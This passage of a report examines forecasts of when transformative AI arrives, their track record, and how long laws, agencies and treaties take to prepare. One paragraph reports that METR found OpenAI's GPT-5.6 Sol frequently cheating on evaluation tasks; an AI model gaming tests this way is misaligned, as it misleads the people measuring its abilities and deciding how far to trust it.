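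All of these dates assume that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble real work. The writer Ramez Naam disputes both assumptions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If the horizon for real tasks started lower but grew at the same rate, the dates would be five doublings later, which is 15 months at the fast rate and nearly three years at the slow one. Naam thinks the delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

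Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR times contractors who are new to a problem, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. He also got the 16 minutes by adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. But METR found a similar weakness in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving at work that a computer can check. If research depends on work that a computer can't check, the time horizon could reach a year without AI being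 able to run a research programme.

### Simulating automated research

The AI Futures Project simulates what it considers the most important cause of changes in the pace of AI progress, which is AI doing AI research. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't show why progress speeds up or slows down. The project's model tracks effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding and then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Both speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute again. The forecasters give each uncertain parameter a range of values and run the model many times. The share of runs that reach a milestone by a given date is the model's probability that the milestone will be reached by then.

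The first two milestones are defined by what an AI company would hypothetically choose. An Automated Coder exists once the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The next milestone is AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence.

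Past computing power and METR's results are measured, but many of the model's 33 parameters are not. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects in particular to the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that assumption could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model does not use METR's time horizon. It has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand, but it may leave out something that matters.

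The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's faster trend, strong results from new models and the growing use of coding agents.

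Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

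This threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With his other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own study had underestimated the uplift because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

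### The November 2026 update

In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

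The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A year earlier, the project had pushed its dates back by years because it had lower expectations for the same kind of speed-up.

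They then estimated the arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
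| Extend employees' reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these estimates rely on evidence from Anthropic and several on the same METR report, so an error in either source would affect many of them together. The February date also comes from the few runs that were very unlikely under the model. When the forecasters required those runs to also match their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They thought the matter was urgent, so they published before they had settled why the model had been wrong.

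Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind the report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

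Cotra, who now works at METR, says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she wants far more and far better concrete evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

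Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who expects governments or companies to impose pauses would need to add a delay to the model's arrival dates.

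## How well such forecasts have done

How much planners should trust these dates depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which exist for AI test scores but not for the arrival of transformative AI.

### Scoring a forecast

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The second gives an 80% chance to five events, four of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gives people a much better idea of what to expect.

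The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first person scores 0.25. The second scores 0.04 on eight events and 0.64 on the other two, which averages 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, on a set of questions about real events. The best AI model scored 0.101. AI models have probably caught up since, as the title of the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* indicates.

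A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can't be scored meaningfully yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and will arrive only once. Checking every December for twenty years whether AI had crossed the threshold that year would not come close to providing twenty independent tests, because every result would depend on the same event.

As long as the forecast event doesn't happen, the score also barely separates rival forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, those forecasts will score 0.0001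 and 0.0081, both excellent. They will score 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor, if he does. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Six decades of predicted dates

Old predictions are the closest thing to a track record for forecasts of when AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Experts made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the rest. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

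The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those failed predictions had assumed similar waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

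Armstrong and Sotala think the task itself explains the poor results. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. Human-level AI may also require new ideas, which are harder to schedule than steady engineering. People can estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the 19th century.

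A 2012 study of AI predictions could identify only those mistakes where the predicted date was too early. A prediction of AI by 1990 had already failed, but nobody could yet know whether a prediction of 2050 was too late. The median date in the database was 2030, which is close to several current forecasts and may turn out to be about right. Even if it does, the data would not show that the people who chose dates near 2030 knew more than the others.

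The database also overrepresents people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version that omits duplicates and survey averages, leaving 65 predictions. The public statements in it give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. Six predictions from before 1980 were especially early. But most of the computer scientists in Donald Michie's 1970s survey, which covered about ten times as many people, thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. A ministry that takes its dates from interviews and speeches will probably get earlier ones than it would from a survey.

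### Forecasts of test scores

AI test scores become known within a few years, so forecasters can build a record of predicting them. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest with prize money (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each of four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years.

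| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to mislead AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, and the forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. Progress they thought would take almost four years took less than one. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as low.

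Hypermind's software may have been partly to blame, because it limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit had kept the MMLU result outside his range, but he was 90% sure he would have missed on MATH even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. AI's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. AI researchers would probably have done no better, since Steinhardt himself had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were too high.

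The size of the miss was partly due to luck, because the winning MATH result came out on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for that year's forecasts. Forecasters could still have allowed for a jump. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that AI's score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

Predictions for the following year were better. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and the results a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also concludes that experts did fairly well. The experts may have learned from the earlier miss, though two tests in one year can't establish that.

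The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a broader record, although only 38 of its 172 questions have known answers so far. Four of those 38 were about AI, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
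| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives a 1 in 500 chance of all four events, and multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 1 in 32,000, but both figures assume the events are unrelated. They are closely related, because the same advances in language models raised performance on all of them. Much of the record could therefore come from one large error about language models, which makes it weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate what comes next.

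Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The rules would not be suited to forecasting an abrupt acceleration in AI.

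The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel seems to have made a similar mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI released results for GPT-5.2, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. By contrast, one-year forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, although forecasters were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

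### Forecasts that were too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its authors later compared it with events and estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised this to about 75% in a later comparison. A development that the scenario placed two years after its start would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 32 months at 75%.

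Those percentages come from people grading their own work, and they had to decide how to weigh many developments. The scenario was also faster than some of its authors' median forecasts at the time, such as Lifland's 2031 for AI that matches top human experts. The slower pace therefore shows that the scenario has been too fast so far, but it is weaker evidence about whether the authors' full forecasts were well calibrated.

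Forecasters can also overestimate progress in technologies that depend on building things. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The machines captured 10,000. These are only two technologies, and neither is AI, but they are a reason not to assume that forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores will also underestimate how fast hospitals and factories adopt it.

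### Forecasting over decades

The contests covered a few years at most, but many plans need dates further ahead than that. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would change. Long-range forecasts can therefore be informative on some subjects. These subjects change slowly, though, and a forecaster could do well on most of the questions by predicting little change.

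Technology forecasting has a larger record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each year in the data, they used only earlier costs and extended the recent average rate of change. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

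They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the technology's average rate plus a random fluctuation, and later fluctuations don't cancel earlier ones. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

E = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and E is in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from fluctuations that haven't happened yet, so it remains even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. The τ²/m comes from getting the average rate wrong, which matters more the further ahead one extends the line. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the size of the fluctuations too.

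The square root of E gives the typical error, in units of one year's usual fluctuation.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Planners need to know how far off a forecast date is likely to be. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, and on a logarithmic scale their yearly fluctuation was about half as large as a year's progress. A ten-year forecast of when transistors would reach a given cost would therefore typically be off by 3.7 years if it used five years of data, and by 2.1 years if it used sixteen. Good and bad years each tend to come in runs, so the squared errors in the historical record were about twice what the formula gives, which makes the typical error about 40% larger.

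Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more, so fast progress doesn't make a technology easy to forecast. Their results may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the two left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over their whole recorded history. A forecaster partway through that history could not have known which technologies to leave out.

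The choice that mattered most in extending METR's time-horizon trend was which year to start from, and the formula helps with it. For a forecast three years ahead, the part in brackets is 7.5 with two years of data and 4.3 with seven. If the yearly fluctuations are the same size, the typical error is about a third larger with the shorter record, before the fraction at the front adds more. With two yearly changes, the fraction doesn't give a valid answer, because the formula requires more than three. Splitting the data into quarters fixes the fraction but doesn't reduce the error from the part in brackets, because the data still cover only two years.

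That supports starting the trend in 2019. Farmer and Lafond also got better forecasts when they used more years of data, at least up to 16. But using a longer record assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same. If AI's use in research has permanently raised that rate, including the early years would give dates that are too late. We can't tell from the cost data whether this has happened, and product costs may behave differently from AI capabilities.

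Using a second forecasting method may help less than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* applies the same test to Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. If these methods also share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

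### Where the AI measurements come from

Farmer and Lafond could measure costs in the same way every year, but AI forecasters have patchier data. A forecast that runs from computing power to ability and then to a date needs measurements of both computing power and ability for the same systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR 50% time horizon.

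The gap reflects differences in what is published about open and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training computation, but none had a METR horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no estimate of training computation, including all those from 2026. Outsiders therefore often can't check the link for the newest and most capable models.

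Most of the measurements of ability also come from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 (73%) of the 71 test results and similar quantitative findings in the audit. Costa calculates that this is as concentrated as having fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's tasks made AI look better at real work than it is, all 52 results would share the error, and collecting more results from the programme would not reveal it.

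Costa chose the systems partly to study the link between computation and ability, so METR's share of all published AI measurements may well be smaller. METR's own record of its methods and their limits made much of the audit possible, so the audit isn't a criticism of METR.

Changes to a test can also alter the trend. When METR replaced its first set of tasks, seven systems had results on both sets. Costa finds that each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings, or a 2.3-fold rise, on the new ones. How fast progress looks therefore depends partly on which tasks a forecaster uses, and the old and new results can't simply be joined into one series. Seven systems are too few to be sure of the size of the difference, and the statistical interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 doublings. Detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems.

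METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave three incompatible values for the model's time horizon from a single set of tasks, depending on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. A company would want to know about the cheating before giving the model a long task. But a forecaster adding the model to the trend line has to choose one of the three values, and each gives a different date.

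Costa doesn't rule out forecasting. A usable forecast should state exactly what it predicts, which version of a test it relies on, how results from different versions relate to each other, and how many independent sources it has. It should also set the scoring rules in advance. Most dates that reach ministries come with little of this information.

### From test scores to arrival dates

There is only weak evidence that people who predict next year's AI test scores well can also predict when transformative AI will arrive. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely forecasters thought any long-term risk was, so a planner can't find the right long-range view by following the people with the best scores.

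This result concerns the probability of disasters by 2100, not the date of transformative AI, and the resolved questions covered subjects as different as bioweapons and carbon capture. Someone's record on AI questions alone might be better evidence of how well they can predict when transformative AI will arrive. But even perfect forecasts of test scores would not establish that date. The forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH were badly wrong, but a planner who had known the true score of 50% in advance would still have had to guess how soon AI with that score would change anything in a ministry.

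The forecasting record doesn't support the second premise of the argument for a deadline if that premise requires a date accurate to within a year or two. Forecasters have missed by more than that on questions much easier to define than the arrival of transformative AI.

Planners can still use the forecasts, because many decisions don't depend on an accurate median. When forecasts made with several methods move earlier, a government has reason to review plans that assume a long wait, even if nobody can say how much shorter the wait will be. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of the shift robust but the dates themselves highly sensitive to definitions and methods. The direction isn't fully reliable either, since some prominent forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

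Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should dramatically increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline. Doing so makes urgent preparations more urgent, because it brings the early end of the forecast closer. For example, a forecast might have a median of ten years and an 80% interval from 4 to 25 years. If that interval is too narrow and should run from 2.5 to 40 years, the median is still ten years away, but the 10th percentile is a year and a half closer. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would then be ready after the 10th percentile instead of before it.

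The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result in mathematics that it went on to achieve, so officials shouldn't treat a small probability of early arrival as zero. But many other events the superforecasters considered unlikely in the tournament did not happen, so officials can't simply double every small probability either. Nobody knows how much wider the arrival forecasts should be, because there aren't enough arrival forecasts with known outcomes to work it out.

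## How long institutions take to prepare

The third premise of the argument for a deadline is that planners know which preparations are necessary and how long each takes. Past laws, agencies and treaties provide evidence about this, whereas the arrival of transformative AI can only be forecast. But the recorded lead times range from one month to more than 20 years.

Part of that spread comes from differences in when people start and stop counting. A preparation typically has five stages. People recognise the problem, those with the power to act agree on a response, a legislature or agency makes it binding, organisations hire and train staff to carry it out, and everyone learns in practice whether it works. The stages can overlap, but a regulator doesn't protect anyone until it has inspectors. Published durations often cover only the legislative stage, because a bill's dates are recorded and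 it is harder to date when people began to worry about a problem.

The stages without clear dates can be the longest. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms became widely known.

### Workplace safety standards

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took an average of seven years and nine months to develop each of the 58 significant standards it issued between 1981 and 2010, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The fastest took 15 months, while a standard for scaffolds on construction sites took 19 years. GAO counted from when OSHA first made its work on a standard public to the final rule, so the figures leave out the time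 OSHA took to notice the hazard and the time employers took to comply.

On average, 54 of the 93 months had passed before OSHA published a proposal. Timing the standards from the proposal would have given 39 months and missed more than half of the process.

Much of the early work is showing that a standard is feasible. The Supreme Court requires OSHA to show that employers can meet a standard both technically and economically, and other courts have ruled that it must do this industry by industry. Staff collect the evidence by visiting workplaces, generally only with the employer's consent. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. Officials and experts also blamed shifting priorities for delays, though the files contain little evidence of these shifts. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes GAO's Revae Moran saying that 19 years for a scaffold standard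 "doesn't necessarily make sense".

Lead time, like an arrival date, is better described by a distribution than by an average. OSHA finished 21 of the 58 standards within five years and needed more than ten years for 16 of them. By that record, an agency with five years would have about a 36% chance of finishing a standard in time. The true chance is probably lower, because the 58 include only standards that OSHA finished. They leave out, for example, a silica standard that OSHA had been working on since 1997 and still hadn't finished when GAO reported 15 years later. But OSHA may be slower than most agencies. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency.

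Congress or the courts had set time frames for nine of the OSHA standards, and these took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the others. This is some evidence that outside pressure shortens lead times, but the time frames may not account for the whole difference. Congress had exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, and it probably intervened where people already agreed that something had to be done.

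The fastest standard, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, but a court struck it down. OSHA could also issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it hadn't done so since 1983 because it found the legal test so hard to meet. An agency that began a new standard in November 2026 and also took 15 months would finish in February 2028. Most of the estimates that the AI Futures Project published in the same month the agency began put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher before then.

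### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months later. Its strictest duties for companies concern high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. These duties were to apply to standalone systems from August 2026 and to AI built into products from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

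The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for postponing the original date. The technical standards, specifications and guidance that would show companies how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would oversee the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the date would risk making the rules less effective and would raise compliance costs by more than they could justify. These are the legislators' stated reasons. The regulation also reduces paperwork for smaller firms, so easing the burden on business was clearly another motive.

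*Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that only 20% of an expert panel thought organisations would be ready as the requirements phased in over the following 12 months, while 47% thought they wouldn't. One panellist called two years "just about the minimum" for an organisation to prepare. Another, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, guessed that working out what the law means in real products would take most of a decade. The experts had expected trouble mainly inside companies, but the governments and standards bodies that companies were waiting for also missed their own deadlines.

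The high-risk duties are now due to apply to standalone systems more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to AI in products more than seven years after it. Those dates could also slip. Work on the standards was still under way when the postponement won final approval, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The postponement took eight months, about a fifth of the time the Act itself took. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for standalone systems. A narrow amendment is easier to pass than a new law, and everyone involved knew the deadline.

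### Treaties and whole states

A treaty requires agreement among governments as well as within them. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, just over eight years after the resolution. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

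How long the treaty to protect the ozone layer took to prepare depends on the starting date. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy stratospheric ozone. The Montreal Protocol, which limits these gases, entered into force fourteen and a half years later, in January 1989. The formal negotiations took only about nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987, but before they began, scientists had spent more than a decade improving the evidence and governments had agreed on a framework convention. Using nine months as the lead time for a treaty therefore leaves out most of the preparation.

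Improving a whole state takes longer still. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* found that the 20 fastest reformers of the twentieth century took an average of 17 years to get the military out of politics, 20 years to achieve a functioning bureaucracy and 27 years to bring corruption under reasonable control. Most countries would presumably be slower. But the report is about countries affected by conflict and weak government, and a state that already has competent courts and tax offices doesn't need 20 years before it can regulate AI. A 2030 deadline for preparing institutions is hardly realistic for a state without them.

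### What made the fast cases fast

On 20 March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whom employers might otherwise lay off during the COVID pandemic. Employers could claim from 20 April. The tax authority managed this in a month partly because employers had been reporting their staff's pay to it every payday since 2013.

The tax authority had only annual tax returns for the self-employed. The government announced their scheme six days after the first one, but claims didn't open until 13 May, and the newly self-employed couldn't claim because they had not yet filed a return. The same government and tax authority ran both schemes in the same crisis. The main difference was the data the authority already held, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that existing capacity made the first scheme's speed possible. Political agreement also mattered.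 Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, which gave the government emergency powers.

The UK set up its AI institute without such an emergency. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute sat inside an existing ministry, so it needed no new law. It also drew on existing capacity, hiring researchers from universities and AI companies and working with outside groups that already tested models.

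The institute launched six months after the taskforce was announced, but getting it to do its main job, testing models before their release, took longer. Bernardi and colleagues report that companies released frontier models that no public body had tested beforehand, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with institutes in several countries. The British and American institutes published a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model in November 2024, 19 months after the taskforce was announced.

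The panel on the AI Act expected the same pattern among companies. Several members thought companies with established compliance teams would cope and those already behind would struggle. If so, how long an institution takes to prepare depends partly on what it could do before it started.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Preparing for even one AI threat involves many tasks with different lead times. Bernardi and colleagues' framework helps to separate these tasks by tracing harm along a chain of events: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Companies and governments can act on the first two steps, for example by not releasing a model. Adaptation means acting on the last three, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

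Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as AI gets cheaper to build. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments would find it hard to supervise every developer who could afford such a system, and the researchers don't think governments should try.

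One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

- **Avoid:** make the attack harder or riskier to attempt. States could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and get better at detecting intruders.
- **Defend:** if someone attacks anyway, stop the attack from doing its initial damage. Defenders could use AI to find and patch weaknesses, and share information about attacks.
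- **Remedy:** if the grid does go down, limit the consequences. Hospitals could have backup power, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how long these measures would take, and they list them to prompt ideas, not to endorse each one. But the lead times clearly differ. An international agreement could take as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, while a hospital can install a backup generator without waiting for an agreement. A government that expects dangerous cyberattacks within two years might therefore start with remedies, even if it would rather prevent the attacks. It would still be exposed to harms that backup power can't address, such as data theft.

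Adaptation is also a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring how well it works. Bernardi and colleagues call society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience". A deadline can apply to one round, such as the first drill for restarting the grid, but adaptation as a whole has no completion date. If each round takes three years and important new capabilities appear every year, society falls further behind even if it started early. The time available for each round depends partly on the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

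### What can wait for advanced AI

Some preparations might be better left until AI can do them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, people who search for drug candidates by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives and produces far more than they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, since it will probably come late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

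Under one test, a problem can wait only if AI will be able to manage it before it arises and before any opportunity to solve it closes. A power grab meets neither condition, because a small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country and would then control the more capable AI that came later.

The chance to prepare for a problem can pass long before the problem appears, because preparation takes time. If states need a treaty in year eight, they may have to start negotiating it in year one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily make the negotiations much faster. People who will make decisions during an intelligence explosion also need years to learn the background. Political terms last for years too, so voters may already have chosen who will be in charge.

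An opportunity can also depend on nobody knowing who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, which would give both a reason to agree now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has much less reason to share. They would have to agree before it became clear who was going to win, which could happen well before any AI threshold is reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise binding would be very hard.

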